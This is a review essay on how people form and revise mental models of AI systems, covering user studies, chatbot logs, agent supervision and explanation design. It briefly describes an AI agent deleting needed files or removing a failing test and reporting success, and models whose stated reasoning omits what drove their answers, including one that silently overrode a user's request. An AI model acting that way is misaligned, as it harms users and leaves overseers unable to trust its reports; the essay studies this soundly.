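People can't test a language model on every question they might ask it, so they have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

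For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one. A small language model trained on the survey could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds.

When users generalise from what a system does well, a more capable system can be less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose there are ten questions of each type. A user who knows the first model's limits gives it only the arithmetic, and it gets all 10 right. A user who decides that the second model is good at mathematics gives it all 30 questions, and it gets 20 right, so a third of the answers this user receives are wrong.

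To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted expectations with each model's actual answers. When a model was right, the score was *b*, the predicted belief that it would be right. When it was wrong, the score was α(1 − *b*), where α is the weight placed on wrong answers. A user who needs to be 50% sure before relying on a model corresponds to an α of 1, and one who needs to be 99% sure to an α of 99. Rescaled to run from zero to one, with higher scores better, the results for a small model and a large one were:

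| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (small model) | GPT-4 (large model) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and lowest when the penalty was largest (the 99% setting). Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. But the gap in the 99% setting is small, and the study used a program to predict what people would believe after seeing a single answer, whereas people who use a model every day see many.

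Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people make these mistakes because they expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. In their test, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for people, and was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard. Yet participants expected it to do worse on those problems. As problems got harder for humans, participants' estimates for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as their estimates for another person. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

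This belief can survive repeated experience. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, either to a human or to the AI, and learned whether each choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds of problem when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

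Some of those participants may have been unlucky rather than stubborn. A person who gave 15 easy problems to humans and 15 to the AI would, by chance, see the AI do at least as well as the humans more than a quarter of the time. But luck does not readily explain the difference between the two presentations, since it affected both groups. A human-like appearance seems to have encouraged people to judge the AI as they would a person. Still, 55% of those who saw the human-like version made the best choice, as did 73% of those who saw the black box.

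Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how parents react to mistakes by Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed parents equally useless answers, some reflecting misunderstandings a person might have and others bizarre. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install one is a more human mistake than advice about baby food. Of the parents who saw the bizarre answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human mistakes. A bizarre answer from a person might suggest that the person is incompetent, but most of Dewey's answers were good.

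People also seem to treat an AI's ability as a single quantity. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they were not. This mental model is simplified in the way Moray described, because it merges several separate abilities into one.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. But they averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard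 ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, so the two findings do not flatly contradict each other. The participants had also seen a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, and people who know how often a tool fails may have less need to guess its ability from the kind of mistake it makes.

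### Habits that form early

Outside the laboratory, people have months to correct a wrong belief about an AI system, but many seem to explore very little. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed the conversations of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Frequent users wrote more complex messages and gave the chatbot more complex tasks than occasional users, and these differences were present almost from the start. The complexity of an individual's messages rose by only 6% to 10% over time. Messages across the whole service changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones.

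*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users, recorded in 2023 and 2024. Users settled on ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions and kept using them for very different tasks. Wording from a user's earliest sessions was 5 to 50 times as likely to recur.

Neither study measured beliefs. A person may repeat a phrase because it works, or because they have never thought of trying another. People may also keep using a system after noticing its failures. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models, often while distrusting them. The paper describes a repeating cycle. After a failure draws attention to a risk, such as invented facts, the student finds a way to limit it,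 perhaps by checking the output, and then finds a reason to accept the risk that remains. One common reason was that people who refused to use the tools would fall behind.

These students had noticed the contrary evidence and changed how they worked. But a justification can also help a mistaken belief persist. A student who decides that a model is unreliable only for references may be right, or may have stopped checking its other output too soon.

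Users can learn from experience when they can recognise mistakes. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people with fluent or intermediate language skills came to understand a translation system's errors better with practice, while those with basic skills struggled. Missing words and garbled sounds helped people spot mistakes, and translations that got the topic wrong were the hardest to detect. Practice probably helps less when wrong answers look just like correct ones.

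Users' growing confidence in a system does not prove that they are learning. In a study of personalised chatbots, *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. They may have learned to use it better, but they may also have been like the students in the life-support experiment, whose trust in a computer grew with each correct diagnosis although they had never seen it fail.

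### Beliefs that go out of date

A user's accurate belief about an AI system can also become false within a few months because the technology has changed. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a reasoning test in which humans could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Someone who concluded in March that AI could not solve such problems had judged the evidence correctly, but the belief was false by November. The Kegworth captain's belief about smoke in the cabin had similarly been true of an earlier aircraft.

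One new attempt can be enough to reveal such a change. If we take the two scores as very rough estimates of a model's chance of solving one problem, a success is about 70 times as likely at the November level as at the March level. A failure is only about three times as likely at the March level as at the November level, so it is much weaker evidence.

But people who think an AI system cannot do something have little reason to ask it again, so they see nothing that would change their minds. The participants who assigned mathematics problems faced the same difficulty, because they learned how the AI had done only when they chose it. Users who overestimate a system are better placed to correct their beliefs, because they keep giving it work and may notice its failures.

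Knowing that a system has changed may prompt people to reassess it. Zhu and colleagues found that users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting again with how they phrased their requests. Users reached the two models through separate entry points in that service, so the change was obvious. The participants who corrected boxes around faces also believed the system had been updated, and their earlier experience did not affect how closely they followed it. Users don't get this prompt when a company improves a chatbot without telling them.

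Even an up-to-date belief about a model can overlook the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard setup. A user who blames "the AI" for a failure may be failing to distinguish the model from the software around it, when only the software needs to change.

The same caution applies to research on users. Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5, and Vafa and colleagues tested models available by 2024. Their findings about where those models failed are now out of date, though their findings about how people generalise may last longer. People have since had much more experience with AI, however, and Vafa and colleagues expected that this might change how they judge it.

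### Supervising an AI agent

Most of these studies concern people who read one answer at a time. An AI agent instead takes many steps to carry out a task, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, and the person supervising it is an operator. Anthis and colleagues mention repeated work with agents as one reason findings about simpler tools may not apply to modern AI.

Programmers who use AI agents can get stuck in all three ways. A programmer running several agents may keep correcting one while another deletes files the company needs. A programmer may also keep blaming a fault on the database after the agent's tests point to another cause. Someone who believes the agent always reads the whole program before changing it may explain each exception as a careless slip.

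An agent can also hide the evidence its operator needs. If it reports that a program now passes all its tests, it may have repaired the program or removed the failing test. The report is equally likely in both cases, so it gives the programmer no reason to favour either, however many times the agent has reported success before. The programmer could tell which happened by checking which files the agent changed, much as a look at the control wheel would have helped the China Airlines captain.

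## How common explanations affect users' mental models

When an AI agent reports that a program passes its tests, the programmer learns little about what the agent did. A common remedy is to have the system explain its outputs. The hope is that explanations will correct a user's mental model by supplying evidence that the outputs alone do not. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. The user attends to the explanation.
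2. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what really produced the output.
3. It bears on the belief that is wrong.
4. The user changes that belief instead of interpreting the explanation to fit it.

### Trust, agreement and prediction

Studies of explanations measure at least three outcomes and often confuse them. Trust is how reliable the user thinks the system is. Agreement is how often the user accepts its answers. Prediction is how well the user can say in advance what the system will do with a new case, including one it will get wrong. Only better prediction shows a better mental model. A bank clerk may trust a loan program and accept all its answers without being able to predict its decision on the next applicant, while a clerk who knows which applicants the program gets wrong will often overrule it.

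To test whether an explanation helps people predict a system's answers, researchers have to compare predictions made with and without it. If the system is usually right, someone who knows the subject can predict most of its answers just by working out the correct ones.

*Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) describes an early experiment in which more than 200 people saw examples of a system's decisions with various explanations, then took a test of their understanding. The system used a decision tree, a fixed series of questions about the inputs that ends in an output. "Why" explanations gave the conditions that had led to an output, and "why not" explanations gave the reason the system had not produced a different one. People who saw "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more.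 People who saw "why not" explanations understood it less well but still performed adequately.

Trust and understanding rose together in that experiment, but in later ones they often came apart.

### Reading the explanation

People read explanations selectively. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender, along with explanations on paper. One sheet gave the reasons for choosing the current song. Another listed every input the recommender could use, and some participants also had a diagram of the whole process. Participants consulted the sheet about the current song nearly every time and the more general sheets much less often. The sheet about the current song was the only one that changed during the session, which may be why they consulted it most.

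At some stage, every participant assumed that the recommender used information it lacked, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant read the list of inputs several times and still asked whether the computer considered a song's lyrics. After reading the list again, she decided that it probably did not.

People may also see little reason to read an explanation they cannot act on. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and others in which users had no direct control over a system's reasoning and showed very little interest in any explanation of it.

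### Faithful and complete

An explanation can mislead by including something false or by leaving out something important. Kulesza and colleagues define soundness as how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, which is what faithfulness means here. They define completeness as how much of the system the explanation covers.

Their recommender first searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for people with similar taste and took artists from their lists. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of those artists' songs to play. The most faithful explanations showed a sample of the actual trees, while the least faithful replaced all 100 with a rule about a single input. The more complete explanations listed more of the similar listeners and included the diagram of the process. The researchers scored each participant's mental model by counting correct statements about the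 recommender and subtracting incorrect ones.

| Explanation | Mental models | Trust in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and complete | Three of the four best scores | High for most |
| Simplified but complete | Second-best average | The three lowest ratings |
| Faithful but incomplete | Among the worst | Higher than for the simplified one |

The people who trusted their explanations least formed better mental models than those whose explanations were faithful but incomplete. Participants who saw the real trees tended to study them closely, and expressed about twice as many doubts and questions as the others. Another group, whose explanations were moderately faithful and moderately complete, mostly scored low.

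Each group had only four or five people, so these differences are suggestive at best. The scores also reflect what people could say about the recommender, which may differ from how well they could predict what it would do.

Participants with the simplified explanation could see that something was wrong. One wondered why it kept coming back to loudness. Problems are harder to notice with language models because they write their own explanations in fluent prose. Many also produce a chain of thought, a text in which the model works towards an answer before giving it. This text can be plausible without reflecting how the model actually reached its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), which covers 9,154 trials on 11 leading models, reports that models' stated reasoning systematically leaves out things that influenced their answers.

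Most research of this kind plants a hint in a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks at more ordinary requests. In one example, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. Its reasoning gave no sign that it would override the request, so anyone reading it would have predicted the wrong story. Because the reasoning gave no false cause, it was incomplete rather than unsound in Kulesza's terms. The paper offers such cases as examples and does not estimate how common they are.

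Readers may also misjudge which parts of the reasoning mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one.

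Participants answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none scored as high as 50%. People who took longer did no better, and neither did those who used AI more often. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Scores differed greatly between models, with participants scoring 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

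However, the test can mark a reasonable answer wrong. In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. A reader might choose the earlier sentence that repeats the distance. The correct answer was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because without it the model began differently. Deleting the repeated distance changed nothing, presumably because the distance was still in the problem itself. Levy and colleagues therefore show that people cannot tell which sentences affect the later text. Their participants might still have predicted the models' final answers well, since the problems were easy and the models solved them all.

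### Features and structure

Feature explanations, like those on the office door displays, name a system's inputs without showing how the system combines them. A user who is wrong about how the inputs combine can therefore read any number of faithful feature explanations without discovering the mistake. A structural explanation describes how the system's parts combine to produce its outputs.

An invented loan program shows why. It rates an applicant's risk of default at 80% if the applicant has a bad credit record and is also self-employed, and at 20% otherwise. If half of all applicants have bad records, half are self-employed, and the two are unrelated, the average rating is 35%. A common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, divides the gap between this average and an applicant's rating among the inputs. It does so by averaging how much each input changes the expected rating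 over every order in which the inputs could be added:

| Applicant | Rating | Due to credit record | Due to type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad record, self-employed | 80% | +22.5 points | +22.5 points |
| Good record, employee | 20% | −7.5 points | −7.5 points |
| Bad record, employee | 20% | +7.5 points | −22.5 points |

Every row adds up correctly, but a clerk who has seen only the first two would reasonably conclude that a bad record adds 22.5 points and being an employee subtracts 7.5. For the third applicant, the clerk would expect 35 + 22.5 − 7.5, or 50%, but the program gives 20%. One sentence explaining the program's rule, "the risk is high only if both are true", would have prevented the mistake.

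Teaching people the structure did help in *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012). In this experiment, 62 people used an internet radio service they could steer by rating songs or typing words such as "garage rock". Everyone had a 15-minute lesson in how to use the service, and 30 had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it measured the similarity of two artists. The service compared the words people used to describe each artist and gave more weight to distinctive words. A user who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer the service better than "oldies".

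The researchers then asked six questions about which action would best produce a given change in the music. This comes close to measuring prediction. Participants who had learned the structure scored significantly higher, both straight after the lesson and five days later. Everyone used the service during those five days, but neither group's score changed significantly, so using it had not taught the other participants what the extra lesson taught.

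People's satisfaction with the music did not depend on which lesson they had or on how sound their final mental model was, though those whose models improved most during the five days were slightly more satisfied. The small music library may have disappointed people however well they steered the system.

The experiment is limited evidence about explanations in general. A person gave the lesson, and the researchers had built it around the same actions that the questions tested. Participants were also new to the service, so the lesson gave them a first model rather than replacing an old one.

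### Feeling that one understands

After five days, the participants who had not learned the structure were nearly as confident as those who had. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while their scores stayed about the same. The other group's final average rating was 5.3.

Rozenblit and Keil called this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people think they understand devices and natural phenomena in more depth than they do, and rate their understanding lower when they have to explain them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read feature explanations. Their participants studied a program that combined 100 decision trees to predict whether borrowers would default. A table of Shapley values showed how much each fact about a borrower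 had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

In an online version, 107 participants rated their understanding of the program at 4.33 out of 7 on average after seeing only its predictions. This rose to 4.75 after they saw the explanations. They then had to predict the program's output in eight cases and got an average of 2.66 right, when guessing would have given 1.86. After seeing their results, they lowered their rating to 3.64, below where they had started.

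In a second version, a researcher supervised 40 people by video. They explored the explanations for about 10 minutes, compared with less than four online, and got an average of 2.85 right. The extra time seems to have helped very little, though the two groups differed in other ways. Writing down how the program worked did lower these participants' confidence, from 4.60 to 3.95. A person can become less sure of understanding a system without giving up any particular belief about it, so this result need not conflict with the firefighter experiments, in which writing an explanation strengthened a belief.

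Chromik and colleagues' experiment shows that people felt they had learned more from the explanations than they could use. Everyone they tested had seen explanations, so the results cannot show whether the explanations improved prediction. The final drop in confidence is unsurprising, since anyone who learns that they got three out of eight right will probably think less of their understanding.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made the missing comparison for GPT-4, an old language model. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. In a second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions in 700 and could easily be chance. Some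 of the extra confidence may have come from considering the questions a second time.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the next question, but they did harm when they were persuasive and irrelevant. For example, one participant read that mail carriers' work was less dangerous than certain other jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

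Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict what a model will do, but their stronger evidence comes from other language models acting as judges. A weaker judge improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, whereas people had to guess every time. An explanation could therefore raise a judge's score just by leading it to answer more often.

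Differences in design may also explain why Lim's participants learned so much and these participants learned so little. A "why" explanation of a decision tree reveals part of the rule the system follows, so a few explanations can show most of the tree's structure. The loan program's table, by contrast, condensed the votes of 100 trees into one number per input. GPT-4's explanations did not have to reflect how it reached its answers.

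Language models may inflate people's sense of understanding in other subjects too. Aslanov (2025) reports in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* that asking ChatGPT about a phenomenon magnifies the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Fitting the explanation to the belief

People can read a faithful, relevant explanation and still take from it only what they already believed. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned*. In the first, 607 members of the public decided whether to lend money to strangers after seeing ten of each borrower's traits. They made ten decisions alone, made twenty with an AI's predictions, and then repeated the first ten alone. Half of them also saw how much each trait contributed to each prediction.

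Participants initially gave the most weight to how agreeable a borrower was, but the explanations showed that this trait hardly affected the predictions. Participants gave it 45% less weight while they could see the explanations, then went back to relying on it as before once the explanations were removed. They already suspected that competitive people were less likely to repay, and the explanations matched this belief. The weight they gave to competitiveness more than doubled, and the change lasted.

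The explanations made people's decisions worse. People who saw them made the most profitable decision 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only the predictions. When the system predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay, people who saw the explanations overruled it 47% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so overruling it for that reason counted the trait twice. The explanations reduced agreement with the system but not trust in it, since both groups expected it to be about equally accurate. The experiment did not test whether the explanations helped people predict what the system would do.

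In the second experiment, 153 property experts stated how much features such as a balcony added to or subtracted from the price of a flat in Frankfurt or Cologne. Those who then saw an AI system's price predictions with feature explanations changed these beliefs by €299 per square metre on average, compared with €165 for those who saw the predictions alone. When experts held a belief confidently, every extra €100 in the explanation shifted it by about €45 if the explanation matched the belief on whether the feature raised or lowered the price, but by only about €15 if it did not. For beliefs they held less confidently, the difference between matching and conflicting explanations was small enough to be due to chance.

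Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because someone following Bayes's rule would give welcome and unwelcome explanations the same weight. But that holds only if the person doesn't doubt the explanation. An experienced estate agent who reads that balconies lower prices has some reason to suspect the program, just as an operator has some reason to suspect a light that conflicts with a well-supported diagnosis. The experts' caution alone doesn't prove that they were biased, though they may have been.

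The experts were less cautious about where they applied what the explanations had taught them. At the end, each expert priced a flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market, without help. The earlier explanations had linked a low share of Green voters in a district to lower prices. When the flat was in such a district, experts who had seen the explanations priced it at €3,140 per square metre on average, compared with €5,141 among those who had seen only predictions.

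These beliefs were about borrowers and housing. An expert could learn the lesson about Green voters and still be unable to predict the program's next estimate. The experiments therefore apply to mental models of AI systems only by analogy, though people may well treat explanations of a system just as selectively.

*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) gives some direct evidence that explanations affect users' mental models. It describes a user study of a program that detects fake reviews partly from single words. When participants could not make sense of the highlighted words, they ignored them or made up reasons that had nothing to do with how the program worked. Explanations that described broader patterns of language led eight participants to think about those patterns instead of guessing at individual words. But one participant said that an explanation increased their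 confidence only when its reasoning made sense. Users who judge explanations this way will tend to reject an accurate explanation of a program that works strangely, and accept a false one that sounds sensible.

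## Designing explanations that help people revise a mental model

Users who accept an explanation only when it makes sense to them are checking it against what they already believe. Designers often write explanations without knowing those beliefs. The feature explanations on the office doors, for example, were not tailored to the reader, although the eight workers held four different kinds of mental model. Researchers have tried several ways of starting from the user's beliefs, but have mostly tested them on students and online volunteers rather than operators.

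### Naming the mistake and supplying the true cause

A refutation text contains a common misconception, a statement that it is wrong, and an explanation of what is right. One example begins with the belief that the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered species, followed by a denial and the fact that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. An ordinary text would give only the date, which readers could learn without noticing that it conflicts with something they believe. Having both ideas in mind at once is supposed to make readers notice the conflict. The old belief stays in memory, but the correction should come to mind more readily afterward.

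Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, pooled 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than people taught in other ways. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the comparison group. Refutation texts tend to be longer, but the advantage was still 0.45 standard deviations in the 18 comparisons where the texts differed in length by less than a tenth, so extra reading does not explain the result.

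The true advantage may be smaller, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. A standard correction for this reduces the figure to 0.28, and six comparisons from dissertations gave only 0.11, which could be due to chance. However, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) found an advantage of 0.37 in a larger analysis that included 18 unpublished reports, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*. A modest benefit therefore seems well established, at least for school and university science. Danielson and colleagues say that a deeply rooted idea may need a longer, more interactive lesson than a single text. An operator's model of a plant is built up over years, so it is probably deeply rooted.

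It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Schroeder and Kucera found no sign that it faded, but only two of their comparisons tested people after more than a month. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* describes experiments in which readers could apply a corrected belief to another text read soon afterwards, but not to one read after a longer gap.

Correcting a belief works better when the correction offers another explanation. In a standard experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one says the closet was empty. Many readers remember the correction but still blame the paint when they explain the fire. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found that supplying another plausible cause reduced this lingering influence more than a simple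 denial did. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated one of Johnson and Seifert's experiments, but that experiment tests the lingering influence, not the remedy.

Warnings also help, but not enough. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that people relied less on retracted information, but still relied on it, after a detailed warning about its continued influence. A general reminder that published facts may be unchecked helped even less.

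If an operator in the plant has a mental model with no pump, saying only that "the valve is not stuck" would leave them unable to explain the low flow. The explanation "the valve is open, and the flow is low because the pump has stopped" gives them the missing part to add to their model.

The hardest part of this method is finding out what people believe, since writers can refute only the misconceptions they know about. Refuting a misconception early also helps, before people have had time to think of reasons for it. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that false beliefs persisted more after correction when people had thought of reasons for them, much as in the firefighter experiments.

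### Contrasting the system's answer with the user's

When people ask why something happened, they often mean "why this, and not what I expected?" Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, designed explanations to answer that question. In their online experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

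For Natalie, the AI suggested pilates. Some participants saw a one-sided explanation, which listed everything in favour of pilates. Others saw a contrastive explanation, which presented resistance training as the choice many people would make and noted that it might build more muscle but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular choice with a statistical model of what earlier volunteers had chosen without help.

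Participants did 14 tasks with one kind of help or none, then five more on their own. These are their scores on the last five, adjusted for how well they had done at the start:

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer, given first | 43% |
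| Contrast with the answer most people would give | 47% |

The contrast with the popular answer did significantly better than the one-sided explanation. Its advantage over the contrast with a random alternative was less certain, so some of the benefit may come from comparing any two options, even if the user had neither in mind.

People took the final test right after the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts. The test also measured how well people chose exercises, not how well they understood the AI. The evidence on understanding is less encouraging, since Lim, Dey and Avrahami found that "why not" explanations did worse than "why" explanations.

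Contrastive explanations also did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people with its help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it, and they followed its bad advice about as often with a contrastive explanation as with a one-sided one. The design may be partly to blame, because when the AI was wrong, the explanation usually contrasted its choice with another wrong one.

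### Asking for a prediction first

People who learn a result before they have predicted it can easily believe they would have expected it. Writing down a prediction first makes a failed mental model harder to overlook. Some textbook writers apply this idea by posing a question before explaining why the common answer is wrong. A 2017 meta-analysis by Armağan and colleagues reported a very strong effect for such texts, but Schroeder and Kucera point out that the paper's abstract and results section give different figures.

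Some participants in the exercise experiment answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, which comes close to testing this method. They learned no more than those who saw the contrast immediately and were no better at resisting the AI's mistakes. They also felt less competent and less free to choose. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation of why someone's own answer is worse than the AI's is especially persuasive, even when the AI is wrong.

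However, these participants were deciding which exercise was best, not predicting what the AI would suggest, so the experiment does not show whether predicting what a system will do helps people understand it.

### Teaching where and why the system fails

Users have few chances to discover the limits of a system that usually works, so a teacher can deliberately show them its failures. In *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) propose "cognitive tutorials", lessons about a system that can supplement or replace the system's own explanations. The thesis *Explicit Rule Learning* covers one such method, which aims to teach users when they can trust an output and which conditions might change it. Users can learn this about a robot by moving its camera to an odd angle and seeing that it no longer recognises a familiar object.

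A recent test of a self-driving car shows why users need to know the reason for a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and its safety driver assumed that it had detected the cyclist. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) added a network to the car's planning software to explain its decisions. The network translates the software's internal signals into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The last stage of the software has to use those concepts to choose a path, so the concepts that the driver sees affect the decision.

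MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the explanations showed the software had not been properly set up to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because its emergency braking took over at close range. It would have stopped whether the driver's belief or the true explanation was correct, so watching it stop repeatedly could not have exposed the mistake. A driver who knew the reason could slow down or take control sooner.

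This resembled the feature explanations that did little for the office workers. It may have helped here because the driver was wrong about which input mattered, not about how the inputs combined.

Results from one driver on a private track are weak evidence, but the researchers also ran a larger online study with situations recorded on Las Vegas roads and again found that the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

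Someone has to find a system's failures before a tutorial can teach them, and the tutorial goes out of date when the system changes. Focusing too much on failures could also make users underestimate a system, as happened to the people in the cooking study who saw the system's weaknesses first.

### Letting users correct the system

People can also learn how a system works by changing it. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this with a program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. The program started from the sizes of the folders and then adjusted the odds for every word it recognised. For a message with one such word, the calculation is roughly:

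odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (frequency of the word in hockey messages ÷ its frequency in baseball messages)

Suppose the hockey folder holds three times as many messages as the baseball folder, and the only word the program recognises in a new message is twice as common in baseball messages. The odds are 3 × ½, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of hockey, so the program chooses hockey even though the word points to baseball.

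The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. Forty of them could see the program's reasoning, add or remove words, and drag a bar to make a word count for more or less. Arrows and shading then marked what had changed. The other 37 could only tell the program which folder a message belonged in. After half an hour, everyone took a written test about how the program would sort new messages:

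| What the question tested | Could see and correct the reasoning | Could only sort messages |
|---|---|---|
| Words with an obvious link to the topic | 7.3 out of 8 | 6.7 out of 8 |
| Words with no obvious link | 6.8 out of 8 | 2.8 out of 8 |
| Folder size | 1.8 out of 8 | 0.6 out of 8 |
| Total | 15.8 out of 24 | 10.4 out of 24 |

Most of the gain came from words with no obvious link to the topic. But during the test, only the people who had seen the reasoning had a sheet showing which words the program used, and some of them may have read the answers from it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of correcting it.

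Most people in both groups got every question about folder size wrong, although the group of 40 had a bar chart on the screen showing its role. They could drag a word's bar up and down and watch the predictions change, but they couldn't do this for folder size. That may be why they learned about words and not about folders, though they may also have overlooked the chart.

This method works best when the system responds at once. The *EXPLAIN Guidebook*, written for process industries, warns that retraining a complex model after feedback can take hours or days. By then, a user may not connect the change with the correction. Users can also make a system worse, so the message-sorting program had an unlimited undo button. Operators of a power plant would need to experiment on a simulator.

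### Arguing against one's own view

A person can also test a belief without any explanation from the system, by asking what they would expect to see if the belief were false. In experiments on social judgement, people who considered the opposite in this way became less biased than people told to be as fair as possible. The question probably helps because it gives people something specific to look for.

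Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit among experts who estimated a value after hearing a figure that might sway them. The figure influenced the experts less if they first listed arguments against it. Unlike a refutation text, this method does not require anyone to know in advance what the person believes.

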